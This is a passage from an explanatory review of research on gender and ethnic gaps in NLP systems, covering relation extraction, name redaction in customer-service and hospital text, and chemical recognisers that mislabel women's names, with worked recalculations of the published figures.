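To record a fact about Charlotte Reed, software must recognise her as a person and also label her relation to another entity, such as employer, spouse or occupation. Many systems can also answer "no relation", which is usually the right answer in some datasets. Peng and colleagues report that it is the right answer for 79.5% of the examples in TACRED, the dataset they used to compare names with context. A system trained on such data will tend to answer "no relation" when the evidence is weak. If that answer is wrong, the output doesn't show that a fact is missing.

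A missed marriage affects both spouses, while a missed occupation affects only one person, such as Beatrice, the invented engineer from the first section. A search for the marriage that starts from either spouse will fail unless the system finds the fact in another text. Missing facts can also lead to further gaps, because some programs, which Kraft and Usbeck describe, predict missing facts in a knowledge base from the facts it already contains. If the knowledge base lists few women as engineers, such a program may be less likely to predict that occupation for other women.

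### How Gaut and colleagues built WikiGenderBias

Gaut, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction*, the published version of the paper that introduced Beatrice and Ben, tested whether real systems make more of these errors for women. They built a dataset called WikiGenderBias, with over 45,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The method works roughly like this:

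1. Take a fact from DBpedia, a database that draws on the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. An example is (Michelle Obama, spouse, Barack Obama).
2. Collect sentences from the person's Wikipedia article that mention both halves of the fact.
3. Assume that these sentences state the fact, and label them with its relation.
4. Record whether the article is about a woman or a man.

Researchers call this distant supervision. It takes little effort, but the assumption in step 3 often fails. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from another dataset built this way from New York Times articles. A sentence reporting that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw is labelled as giving his place of birth.

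Crowd workers checked the WikiGenderBias test set to keep such errors out of the results. The test set makes up about a tenth of the data and is balanced between women and men.

The dataset covers four relations: spouse, birth date, birth place and hypernym. A hypernym is a word for a broader class, such as "bird" for "robin". DBpedia mostly uses hypernyms for occupations, so Beatrice's hypernym would be "engineer".

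### The disparity score

Gaut and colleagues computed an F1 score for each relation twice, once on sentences from men's articles and once on sentences from women's. Their disparity score combines the differences into one number:

disparity score = (1/n) × the sum over all relations of |F1 for men − F1 for women|

Here n is the number of relations, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. An invented example shows how it works:

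| Relation | F1, men's articles | F1, women's articles | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Hypernym | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Birth place | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The disparity score is 0.04 / 4 = 0.01. Without the absolute values, a system that did much worse on women for one relation and much worse on men for another could appear fair, because the two differences would cancel out. The separate F1 scores are more informative than the disparity score, which doesn't show which group fares worse and can make a gap in one relation look small when two others have no gap.

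### Lower scores for women's marriages

The test covered eight variants of OpenNRE, a popular open-source relation extractor, all using types of neural network that predate BERT. Every variant's F1 score was higher on sentences about spouses from men's articles than on those from women's, by between 0.024 and 0.041.

If precision were 0.90 for both groups, an F1 gap of about 0.03 would arise if the system found 80 of every 100 marriages in men's articles and 75 of every 100 in women's. The eight variants agree, which shows that the gap doesn't depend on one network design. But they were trained on the same data and evaluated on the same test, so their results aren't eight separate pieces of evidence.

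Gaut and colleagues also report a difference for occupations, but the gaps for the other three relations were smaller or inconsistent across the variants. They conclude that birth dates and birth places show no such disparity.

The systems did worse on spouse sentences about women than on those about men, even though WikiGenderBias has more of them about women, as Kraft and Usbeck point out. A shortage of women in the data might explain some missed names, but it doesn't explain this result.

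The results by gender compare sentences about women with different sentences about men, rather than the same sentences with the names swapped. A woman's article might say "In 1931 she married the painter Ben Hall", and a man's might say "He lived in Leeds with his wife, Ada". If a system handles the second wording more accurately, and that wording is more common in men's articles, the system will score higher on men even if names have no effect on its output. Gaut and colleagues concede that articles about women and men differ in wording.

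For marriages, there is another reason to doubt that names cause the gap. Most sentences about a marriage name both a woman and a man, so spouse sentences from articles about women and from articles about men probably contain a similar mix of women's and men's names. They differ more in their wording and in which spouse is the subject.

### Ten relations in three datasets

Stranisci, Bassignana and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Biases in Relation Extraction*, extended the comparison to more relations and a newer system. They sorted the relations in three datasets into ten broad types, and looked up the gender of the people in Wikidata. Women were a small minority in all three training sets:

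| Dataset | Text | Who or what labelled it | Women among the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREDFM (English part) | Wikipedia | software, using Wikidata | 20.0% |
| CrossRE | several fields, including news, music and science | human annotators | 11.8% |
| NYT | New York Times | software, using the database Freebase | 17.3% |

The count includes only people whose gender is recorded in Wikidata, where 24.1% of people are women. Part of the shortage of women therefore probably comes from Wikidata and from the texts, but women's share in each dataset is below 24.1%.

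The researchers then trained ReLiK, a relation extractor built on the pretrained model DeBERTa-v3, and compared how often it found relations involving women and men:

recall gap = recall for women − recall for men

The gap is the share of women's relations that the system found minus the share of men's, so a gap of −0.17 means that the share was 17 percentage points higher for men.

| Relation | Example | SREDFM | CrossRE | NYT |
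|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | being married to someone | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.17 |
| Position held | being president of a foundation | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Member | playing for a football club | −0.12 | −0.10 | – |
| Participated | appearing at a convention | −0.07 | −0.01 | – |
| Geographical | being born in a town | −0.09 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Contributes | directing a film | +0.03 | −0.01 | – |
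| Field | being a physicist | +0.05 | – | – |
| Date | being born on a certain day | +0.03 | – | – |

A dash means the relation occurred fewer than ten times. The other two types, language and topic, were too rare to compare by gender in any dataset.

The gap for membership favours men in both datasets with enough cases, but the gaps for relationships and places sometimes favour men and sometimes women. Beatrice's relation, occupation, falls under "field", where the only measured gap slightly favours women. The table therefore does not support the idea that systems are generally worse at extracting facts about women.

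Some of these gaps may be due to chance. A relation needed only ten cases to be included in the table, and if two of those ten involved women, missing one would halve the recall for women. ReLiK was also much less accurate on CrossRE, where its F1 score was about 52 out of 100, than on NYT, where it was about 89.

"Relationship" is also a broader category than Gaut and colleagues' "spouse" because it covers any link between two people, including father and son or two colleagues. If a marriage between a woman and a man counts towards both groups, finding or missing it affects recall for both. The gap in recall would then depend heavily on the other links in the category.

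### More examples did not always help

Stranisci and colleagues also counted how many relations of each type the training data contained per person. They conclude that the recall gaps mostly follow the imbalances in that data. For relationships, the two match in only one dataset of three:

| Dataset | Relationships per woman | Relationships per man | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREDFM | 0.215 | 0.124 | +0.07 |
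| CrossRE | 0.036 | 0.098 | +0.14 |
| NYT | 0.211 | 0.078 | −0.17 |

In the NYT data, the average woman has almost three times as many relationships as the average man, yet the system found fewer of the women's relationships. Gaut and colleagues had a similar result for spouses. Men still have more relationships in total because the data contains almost five men for every woman.

The CrossRE row is based on very little data. All its published per-person figures for women are multiples of 1/55, which suggests the training set contains only 55 women. If so, 0.036 corresponds to two relationships.

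Another of their measures, the false positive balance, is harder to interpret. It compares women's share of the system's wrong predictions with their share of the test data. If women are 20% of the people in the test data but 15% of those in the wrong predictions, the balance is −5 points. Stranisci and colleagues treat a negative balance as a harm to women, because the system tends to predict fewer facts about them. But it could also mean that the system makes fewer false predictions about women, which would not be a disadvantage.

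The balance for women was −3.5% on SREDFM. Training the system on SREDFM first changed the balance from −2.2% to −5.8% on CrossRE and from +5.6% to +0.6% on NYT. Since the same system can have a positive or negative balance depending on the dataset, the measure does little to show whether relation extraction in general favours men.

Relation extraction results often change with the dataset, even in studies that are not about gender. Arzt and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on biographical relations in NYT. It scored an F1 of 0.87 on NYT's own test sentences but 0.45 on a revised version of TACRED. For DeBERTa-v3, the model on which ReLiK is built, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.26. The researchers attribute much of the drop to NYT's noisy labels. A gender gap measured on one dataset may likewise be a poor guide to the gap on another.

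### Guessing the relation from two names

The gaps described so far could all come from the wording of the texts. But several experiments show that systems use names to choose a relation, so names could contribute too.

A system given only the names "Barack Obama" and "Michelle Obama", without the sentence around them, may still answer "spouse", because it has learned about this couple or because two people with the same surname are often married. Han, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, tested BERT in this way on Wiki80, a dataset with 80 relations. BERT chose the right relation in 76.3% of cases from the names alone, 73.4% from the sentence with the names hidden, and 86.1% from both together. *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction* (2020) also reports that names alone did better than context alone in most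 of its tests.

But names and context don't always rank in the same order. Peng and colleagues, whose TACRED results favoured context, also ran BERT on Wiki80 and measured 78.1% for names alone and 81.0% for context alone. The order also depends on the amount of training data. When they trained BERT on 1% of TACRED, its F1 score was 0.220 from names and 0.167 from context. With 10% of the data, context was slightly ahead. Learning how sentences express a relation seems to take more examples than learning which names go with it.

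When a sentence in TACRED said that a woman was born in Washington state, BERT answered that she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" had appeared only with the relation for state of residence, which Peng and colleagues say may have caused the error. BERT seems to have relied on the state's name even though the context was clear.

Benchmarks can reward models for relying on names. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) found that the 15,509 test examples in TACRED have only 420 different names as subjects. One of them, the company ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 examples. *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) found that a standard system often gave the same answer with and without the context. It proposes a harder test, limited to examples in which the names suggest the wrong relation.

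None of these experiments separates gender from the other information in a name, such as whether it belongs to a company or to one famous person, because doing so requires a name-swap test.

### Swapping names in film dialogue

*On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (Sancheti, An and Rudinger, 2024) reports such a test on conversations from film scripts. A language model read a conversation and chose the speakers' relationship from a list of 13, including spouse, lovers, siblings and friends. The researchers counted spouse, lovers and courtship as romantic.

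This task differs slightly from relation extraction, which identifies relations that the text states. Here the model often had to infer the relation from how two people talk. But the output is the same kind of label, and an error has the same effect on a knowledge base.

The test used 327 conversations between a woman and a man. For the comparison by gender, the researchers kept the 271 without obvious gender clues such as "sir" or "father". They chose 30 names each with Asian, Black and White associations, and somewhat fewer with Hispanic associations. The names ranged from almost exclusively male through neutral to almost exclusively female. The researchers paired each name with every other name in its group, in both roles, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 pairs for a group of 30.

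The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, with randomness set to zero. Llama 2 7B found fewer of the romantic relationships between two names of the same gender than between a woman's name and a man's, and it found the fewest between two men's names. The other two models showed similar trends.

Llama 2 7B called relationships romantic less often for same-gender pairs, but its precision for that label hardly changed, staying between 0.78 and 0.84.

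### Why gender is a likely cause

The effects of a name's frequency, length in tokens or second meaning can be mistaken for an effect of gender, as earlier sections described. This is less of a problem in the film test because the same names appear in both same-gender and mixed-gender pairs. If Thomas were simply a difficult name for the model, recall should be lower when it is paired with Emily as well as with James. Lower recall for both two men's names and two women's names than for mixed pairs suggests that the combination of genders matters.

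A test of the model's embeddings supports this. Sancheti and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a name's gender from Llama 2 7B's embedding of it. The classifier was right for 99.9% of White names, 96.4% of Black names, 80.5% of Hispanic names and 53.3% of Asian names, the last slightly worse than always guessing the more common gender. In the film test, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs of women's names was also smaller for Asian and Hispanic names, as one would expect if gender caused the difference, since the model had less information about the gender of those names.

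The wording of the scripts could still have affected the results, since screenwriters may give women and men different kinds of lines. To check this, the researchers compared mixed-gender pairs of names that matched the original speakers' genders with pairs that reversed them. Recall was similar for both, so a mismatch between the names and the lines can't account for much of the drop.

A more basic objection is that a knowledge base is supposed to record what a text says about the particular people in it. Most couples consist of a woman and a man, so when a conversation is ambiguous, two men's names are some evidence that the speakers are friends or colleagues. A model that uses this evidence might be right more often on average, but it would overlook same-gender couples. Sancheti and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses such a model to find married couples for a cheap home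 loan, an offer that same-gender couples would miss.

The test set had no romantic conversations between characters of the same gender, so every same-gender couple in the experiment speaks lines written for a woman and a man. The study therefore doesn't show how the models would handle a script originally written about two women.

### The effect of a single name

Sancheti and colleagues also replaced one speaker's name with "X" and varied only the other. These are the shares of romantic relationships that Llama 2 7B found when the remaining name matched the original speaker's gender:

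| Names | Man's name | Woman's name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 60.5% | 66.6% | +6.1 points |
| Black | 60.7% | 65.7% | +5.0 points |
| Hispanic | 62.9% | 70.9% | +8.0 points |
| White | 63.9% | 68.9% | +5.0 points |

When the name did not match the speaker's original gender, the woman's name still had the higher figure in all four groups, by 2 to 6 points. The differences were small in the other two models, from 0.3 points in favour of men's names to 3.9 points in favour of women's. Those models were also poor at the task. With both names hidden, Llama 2 13B found 30% of the romantic relationships and Mistral found 20%, compared with 69% for Llama 2 7B.

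The researchers offer two explanations. The model may associate women's names with romance in general, perhaps because fiction often casts women as love interests. Or it may treat "X" as someone who could be either gender, and lower its estimate of the chance of romance more for two men than for two women.

This gap is in the opposite direction from the one in WikiGenderBias, where systems did worse on women's marriages. The systems and texts differ too much for the two results to contradict each other, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the gap in WikiGenderBias comes from women's names.

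### Which gaps come from names

Only the film study shows that changing the gender association of a name changes the relation a model predicts. The effect appeared in three language models from 2023, most clearly in Llama 2 7B, and only for romantic relationships. The experiments with names alone show that BERT uses names to choose relations, but not that it uses the gender associated with them. Gaut and colleagues and Stranisci and colleagues measured differences between texts about women and texts about men. Those differences matter to anyone who builds a knowledge base from such texts, whatever their cause, but they are not evidence that the names had an effect.

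WikiGenderBias could supply that evidence if a researcher swapped the woman's and man's names in each spouse sentence, along with words such as "she" and "wife". If the lower scores moved with the names and gendered words, those words would be the cause, but if they stayed with the original sentences, the cause would be how Wikipedia writes about women.

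## Missed names in privacy and medical software

In 2022 Mansfield and colleagues measured how often Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's open-source Presidio failed to redact people's names. Amazon's tool missed slightly more male names, Google's missed clearly more female names, and Microsoft's showed no significant difference.

### Three tools on customer-service messages

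The test used 32 templates from real customer-service chats. Many are short and untidy, such as "hi im NAME", "the order is under NAME" and "NAME and I divorced". The researchers filled them with names from three sources:

- US mortgage applications, with about 4,200 first names and the applicants' race or ethnicity, but not their gender
- New York City birth records from 2011 to 2018, with about 1,800 first names, the baby's sex and the mother's race or ethnicity
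- the 540 members of Congress, with first and last names

A New York name counted as female or male if at least 90% of the babies who received it had that sex. Only 13 of the tested names fit neither category. The table gives the false negative rates.

| Names | Number of names | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, female | 741 | 23.7% | 39.8% | 25.1% |
| New York, male | 618 | 25.6% | 33.1% | 25.3% |
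| New York, neither | 13 | 32.2% | 43.3% | 27.4% |
| Congress, women | 145 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Congress, men | 385 | 13.6% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

Amazon's and Google's gender gaps were statistically significant for both the New York and the Congress names. The test compared the two genders across the 32 templates, so it shows that a gap was consistent from sentence to sentence, but not that another sample of names would produce the same gap.

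Names given to both girls and boys had the highest miss rate with all three tools. There were only 13 such names, so the researchers left them out of the significance tests, and a few difficult names could account for the result.

All three tools did much better on members of Congress, probably because a last name gives the software more information. The choice of sentence template mattered even more. The average miss rate ranged from 6% for the easiest to 100% for the hardest, so a different set of chats could have produced quite different figures.

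These rates weight all names equally, regardless of how many people have them. If Google's tool recognizes common names more often than rare ones, the share of New York girls whose names it would miss could be much lower than 39.8%.

### The gap was largest for Black names

Mansfield and colleagues also divided the New York names by race or ethnicity, counting a name as Black, for example, if more than 75% of the babies with that name had Black mothers. Subtracting the male rate from the female rate in each group gives these gaps, in percentage points:

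| Names | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | −2.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Black | +3.1 | +15.6 | +5.5 |
| Hispanic | −3.8 | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| White | −2.5 | +7.7 | −2.6 |

Black female names had the highest miss rate of the eight groups with every tool: 30.1% for Amazon, 62.8% for Google and 34.7% for Microsoft. Amazon's tool missed a smaller share of female names than male names in the other three racial groups, but a larger share among Black names. Microsoft's overall gender gap is close to zero partly because its gap against Black female names offsets its gap against White male names. The 2020 test of names by gender and race also found gaps that changed direction between groups, but it used only about 15 names per group. This test used 122 Black female names and 101 Black male names.

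The difference between Black female and Black male names was not statistically significant, despite Google's gap of nearly 16 points. Eight groups make 28 possible pairs, and a test that covers them all requires stronger evidence for each pair than a single comparison of women and men would. The result is a good reason to test these names again, but it is weak evidence that the tools perform worse on Black women's names than on Black men's.

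### Names with a second meaning

The names the tools missed most often tend to also be ordinary English words or place names. The researchers looked up each first name in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The tools missed 42% of names that also had a meaning other than a person, and 24% of the rest.

This evidence is more direct than the list of Flair's most common errors in the 2019 test, because it includes the ambiguous names that the tools got right. It confirms that a second meaning makes a name harder to find, but not that second meanings cause the gender gap, because Mansfield and colleagues did not report how many female and male names were ambiguous.

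A rough calculation suggests that ambiguity alone does not explain Google's gap of 6.7 points between female and male names. The rates for ambiguous and unambiguous names differ by 18 points, so if the share of ambiguous names were 10 percentage points higher among female names than among male names, the overall female rate would be 1.8 points higher. A gap of 6.7 points would require a difference of about 37 percentage points, which seems implausibly large. However, the 18 points are an average over the tools, and Google's tool may have had more trouble with ambiguous names than the others.

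The miss rate also varied between names with similar meanings. It was 25% lower for Georgia, a White name in this data, than for Egypt, a Black name, although both are places. One possible reason is that Georgia appears more often as a person's name in the tools' training data, but Amazon and Google did not disclose theirs. The five New York names with the highest miss rates were Egypt, Empress, Asia, Major and Malaysia. All five are Black names, and all but Major are female.

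### Short names

The tools' miss rate also varied with name length. It was lowest for names of six or seven letters and rose as names got shorter. The hardest names from the mortgage data included Man, My, In, Do and So, all Asian or Pacific Islander names. These are also common English words, so a simple comparison by length partly measures how ambiguous the names are.

Name length didn't fully explain the difference between ethnic groups. At almost every length, the tools missed more Asian and Pacific Islander names than Hispanic or White ones. Mansfield and colleagues did not make the same comparison for female and male names.

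The length or ambiguity of names alone cannot explain the gender gaps. Amazon's and Google's tools received the same names in the same sentences, but their gaps went in opposite directions. If female names were shorter or more ambiguous, and this affected both tools in the same way, both should have missed more of them. The tools must respond differently to some property of the names, whether that is gender, rarity or spelling.

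### What frequency matching left open

A tool may also miss a name because the name is rare, so a group with rarer names could have a higher miss rate for that reason alone. Mansfield and colleagues tried to rule this out for race and ethnicity by choosing names that were about equally common in each group.

The study used Census Bureau counts to find how many people in the United States had each name from the mortgage data. Before matching, the average Black name had about 21,600 bearers and the average White name about 41,100. The study then kept only names with between 2,000 and 150,000 bearers, and a statistical test found no significant difference in frequency between the remaining Black, Hispanic and White names. The average Asian or Pacific Islander name had only 488 bearers, so these names needed a separate comparison with equally rare White names.

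Matching names by frequency did not remove the gap for Asian and Pacific Islander names. Google's tool missed 51.2% of them and 18.6% of equally common White names. It missed Black and White names at similar rates in the matched mortgage data (18.1% and 18.5%), but missed more Black names in the unmatched New York data (56.3% and 29.2%). Matching may partly explain the difference between the datasets, but the matched set had only 20 Black names, and they belonged to adult mortgage applicants, not young children.

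The mortgage data doesn't record gender, so the researchers could not match female and male names in this way. Instead, they compared unmatched names from the New York and Congress data. Female names in the New York data are probably rarer on average. The test used 741 female and 618 male names, so if both sets covered the same number of babies, the average female name would have 17% fewer bearers. Rarity could therefore explain part of Google's gap. Amazon's gap is harder to explain by rarity, because its tool did better on the female names.

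A researcher could settle the question by matching the New York names by number of births and running the three tools again. This would not require new data, since the same records include the birth counts.

### Nine methods on hospital notes

Hospitals use similar software to remove patients' names before sharing records for research. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine methods on 100 templates made from hospital discharge notes. The notes average almost 13,000 characters, much longer than customer-service messages, and include full names.

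The researchers made 16 sets of names, each with 20 first names and 20 last names. Half the sets were female and half male. The sets also varied by race or ethnicity, popularity, and the decade when the names were popular. The researchers made ten copies of each template for each name set, which produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

For each attribute, their measure of bias is the average distance between a group's recall and the recall for all groups together. For gender, the gap between the two groups is therefore twice the published figure. For example, if a method finds 92% of female names and 90% of male names, with equal numbers of each, overall recall is 91%. Each group is one percentage point away from that, so the measure is one point, while the gap is two.

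The table shows each method's recall and, for three attributes, the published measure in percentage points.

| Method | Recall | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 62.9% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Stanza | 88.1% | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Flair | 97.4% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 92.5% | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Microsoft Azure | 96.0% | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
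| Google | 86.9% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 0.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Philter | 79.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MIST | 75.1% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The largest gender gap, for MIST, is therefore about 2.6 points. Seven of the nine gender gaps were statistically significant, but with so many mentions, a test can detect a gap too small to matter much in practice. For every method except the rule-based Philter, the figure was larger for race or ethnicity than for gender. The decade in which a name was popular made little difference, with a figure of at most 1.0.

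All nine methods did at least as well on female names as on male ones. In the customer-service test, Google's Data Loss Prevention service, which both studies used, did 6.7 points worse on female names. The service therefore does not always do worse on female names. Google may have changed the software between the tests, or full names in long medical notes may pose a different problem from first names in short messages.

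Flair's result also differs from its result in 2019, when it labelled Charlotte and Victoria as places. Xiao and colleagues used a newer, larger Flair model, built on a pretrained model, which had the highest recall of the nine. They also gave it last names and much more context, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new model.

### Problems with the gender comparison

The two rarest name sets have a flaw that probably makes the gender gap look smaller than it is. The researchers chose names given to exactly five babies of one sex in the 2000s. This produced a "male" set with Nicki, Leslee and Marti and a "female" set with Glenn, Lyle and Heath. Such names may be rare for one sex only because parents usually give them to the other.

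These are only two of the 16 sets, so the effect is limited. If every name in them were counted under the wrong gender, and the true gap were the same size in all sets, the measured gap would be three quarters of the true one. MIST's true gap would then be about 3.5 points instead of the measured 2.6.

Another of their tests used notes that reveal the patient's gender through words such as "Mrs." or "son". Most methods found names more reliably when the name's usual gender matched these words, though the uncertainty was large and spaCy was an exception. If the result holds up, transgender patients whose records still have an old name, and women with names more common among men, face a higher risk that the software will leave their names in the file. Comparing all female names with all male names would not reveal this, because both groups can be affected equally.

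As in the customer-service test, names with other meanings were harder to detect. The two names with the lowest recall were An Dizon and An Son, whose first name is also an English article, and the fifth-lowest was Cleveland Spikes. But when the researchers used only ambiguous first names for the White, Black and Asian groups, most methods still ranked the three groups similarly. Ambiguity made all the names harder to find but did not explain the differences between groups. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for gender.

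Two of the hardest templates contained long lists of medicines with people's names scattered among them, and the surrounding words gave little sign that these were people. Software that detects medicines can make the opposite mistake and label a person's name as a drug.

### Women's names labelled as chemicals

Researchers use chemical recognisers to find drug names in articles and online posts, often as the first step in detecting side effects. *A Comprehensive Study of Gender Bias in Chemical Named Entity Recognition Models* (Zhao, Niazi and Rios, 2024) tested whether these systems label people's names as chemicals, and whether they do it more often with women's names.

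They wrote five templates, each with one name and one chemical. Two examples are "I think NAME is addicted to CHEMICAL" and "Did you hear that NAME has been using CHEMICAL". The chemicals were 200 entries from a medical vocabulary. For each of 14 decades from 1880 on, they took 200 popular names for each gender from the US baby-name data. The number of sentences for each gender is:

5 templates × 200 chemicals × 200 names × 14 decades = 2,800,000

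The 24 systems each combined one of six kinds of embeddings with one of four collections of training text, three of scientific articles and one of Reddit posts. All the systems are purpose-built recognisers, some with embeddings from BERT, and none is a large language model that follows instructions.

Precision was lower in sentences with women's names for 21 of the 24 systems, equal for two, and slightly higher for one. The average gap was 2.4 points for embeddings trained on biomedical text and 4.1 points for those trained on general text. Recall hardly differed, so the systems found the real chemicals about equally well whatever the name, but most of them wrongly labeled more words as chemicals when the name was a woman's.

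Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the systems labelled a name as a chemical, but their figures allow an estimate. Since every sentence has exactly one chemical:

false alarms per sentence = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

One of the worst systems used general-purpose Flair embeddings and CDR, a collection of articles about chemicals and diseases. For women's names, its recall was 0.940 and its precision 0.761, which gives about 30 false alarms per 100 sentences. For men's names, its precision was 0.833, which gives about 19. Some of these false alarms may be other words or wrongly marked parts of a chemical's name, but the sentences differ only in the person's name, so the extra 11 come from switching to women's names. Another system, which used word embeddings from biomedical text, had no false alarms for either gender.

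### Do brand names explain it?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that women's names look more like drug names than men's names do. Chemists often use the endings "-ine" and "-ia", as in morphine and magnesia, and the same endings occur in Caroline and Julia. Drug companies may also prefer feminine brand names, since marketing research has found that consumers see them as warmer.

The researchers checked the role of brands by counting the brand names among 100 chemicals from each of three training collections. Each gap below is the average of the published precision gaps for the six systems trained on that collection.

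| Training text | Brand names per 100 chemicals | Average precision gap |
|---|---|---|
| CHEMDNER (chemistry articles) | 1 | 2.2 points |
| CDR (articles on chemicals and diseases) | 19 | 4.8 points |
| AskDocs (Reddit posts) | 32 | 3.0 points |

The collection with almost no brand names has the smallest gap, which fits the explanation. But AskDocs has the most brand names and only the second-largest gap. Three collections are also too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways, such as size and style.

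Spelling can't be the only cause either. The system with the largest precision gap, 10 points, uses general word embeddings. These ignore a word's letters, so the similar endings of Caroline and morphine could not have affected its labels. A more direct test would compare women's and men's names with the same endings, or remove brand names from the training text and retrain the systems.

### Missed drugs in posts by women and men

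The invented sentences test the effect of names. Zhao and colleagues also tested the systems on real posts from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, where many people state their gender in a form such as "I [F34]". This second test measures how well the systems find drugs that women and men write about, and names have little effect on the result.

The researchers write that most systems did better on men's posts, but in their published table, 17 of the 18 systems trained on scientific articles had higher recall on women's posts, meaning they found a larger share of the chemicals mentioned. The researchers may have confused the signs in their tables, since in the table for the invented sentences a positive difference means that the men's figure was higher, while in the Reddit table it means that the women's figure was higher. In an earlier, 2022 version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues,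 recall was lower on women's posts for all six systems trained on articles and higher for the three trained on Reddit posts. The two versions leave it unclear which gender the systems served better.

The breakdown by type of drug is more informative. Here is the share of mentions that the systems missed for some of the types. The counts are totals across several systems.

| Type of drug | Mentions, women's posts | Missed | Mentions, men's posts | Missed |
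|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptives | 408 | 97% | 33 | 100% |
| Antibiotics | 347 | 44% | 326 | 25% |
| Painkillers | 952 | 20% | 571 | 15% |
| Antidepressants | 1,043 | 34% | 781 | 41% |
| Antipsychotics | 95 | 14% | 47 | 62% |

The systems missed nearly all mentions of contraceptives, in both women's and men's posts. Women mentioned them much more often, so most of these errors were in women's posts. Across all drug types, the systems missed 40.6% of mentions in women's posts and 39.5% in men's. Without contraceptives, the gap would reverse, with about 36% missed in women's posts and 39% in men's.

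A program that collects reports of side effects would miss most reports about the contraceptive pill, even if it never mistook a woman's name for a drug. Its training text would need more examples of how people write about contraception, and adding more women's names would not help.

### Redaction audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer tools based on large language models miss fewer names, but most recent audits don't compare women's names with men's. Walia and colleagues tested several tools on 1,067 police narratives from 2026 or earlier and counted those in which at least one name remained:

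| Tool | Narratives with a missed name |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 with GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

Privacy Filter is a small model that OpenAI released for redaction, and GABRIEL is an OpenAI tool that asks a large language model to find the names. Walia and colleagues developed bc2 themselves and improved its instructions after studying errors in the same narratives, so its 2.1% may be somewhat too favourable. They did not report results by gender.

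It would be a mistake to compare Presidio's 71.3% with the 25% of New York names it missed in 2022. The new figure is a share of documents, not of names. If a tool misses each name with probability m, independently of the others, and a narrative has k names, then:

share of narratives with a missed name = 1 − (1 − m)^k

A tool that misses 25% of names would miss at least one name in 68% of narratives with four names each, and a tool that misses 12% would do so in 72% of narratives with ten. Presidio's result is therefore consistent with either no change since 2022 or a large improvement.

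De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and that this can interact with demographic differences. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a separate evaluation on 32 datasets, found that the filter was better than Presidio at finding personal data, but that its performance dropped sharply on text unlike its training data. Its F1 score was 0.86 on one set of artificial personal data, 0.60 on customer-support text and 0.46 on medical and legal text. A gender gap measured on one kind of text might therefore not carry over to another.

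For popular names, an older result limits how large the gap can be in some language models. Pham and colleagues used 100 popular girls' names and 100 popular boys' names as a baseline for their test of unusual names. GPT-5-mini found 99.6% of them. Even if every miss had been a girl's name, recall would have been 99.2% for girls and 100% for boys, a gap of 0.8 points. The same calculation gives a maximum gap of 5.2 points for GPT-5, which found 97.4%, and 27 points for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which found 86.5%. The real gap could be zero for all three models.

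Models still make errors with popular names that have a second meaning. Pham and colleagues also tested the instructions from Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without revealing who took part. When Claude summarised their simulated conversations, 7.6% of the summaries contained a popular first name that it should have left out. Most of these names are also places, such as Austin and Virginia.

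The most direct recent evidence on gender comes from hospital notes. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in English notes with female and male names from several languages, including Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali. They tested BERT-based recognisers and two families of open language models, Llama and Qwen. Most of the models had been trained for the task on 1,000 notes with American names.

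Zambare and colleagues conclude that there was no gender disparity. The difference in recall was generally below 5 percentage points, though it was larger for the Qwen models on French names. But 5 points is a generous limit, about twice the largest gap that Xiao and colleagues measured in 2023. If a hospital shared notes on 10,000 women and 10,000 men, each with one name, a gap of 4 points would leave 400 more names readable in one group than in the other.

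## Choosing probe sentences and names

The choice of sentences and the choice of names can each change the gender gap that a name-swap test measures. For example, Google's redaction service missed more female names than male names in customer-service messages, but not in hospital notes.

### From hand-written templates to real text

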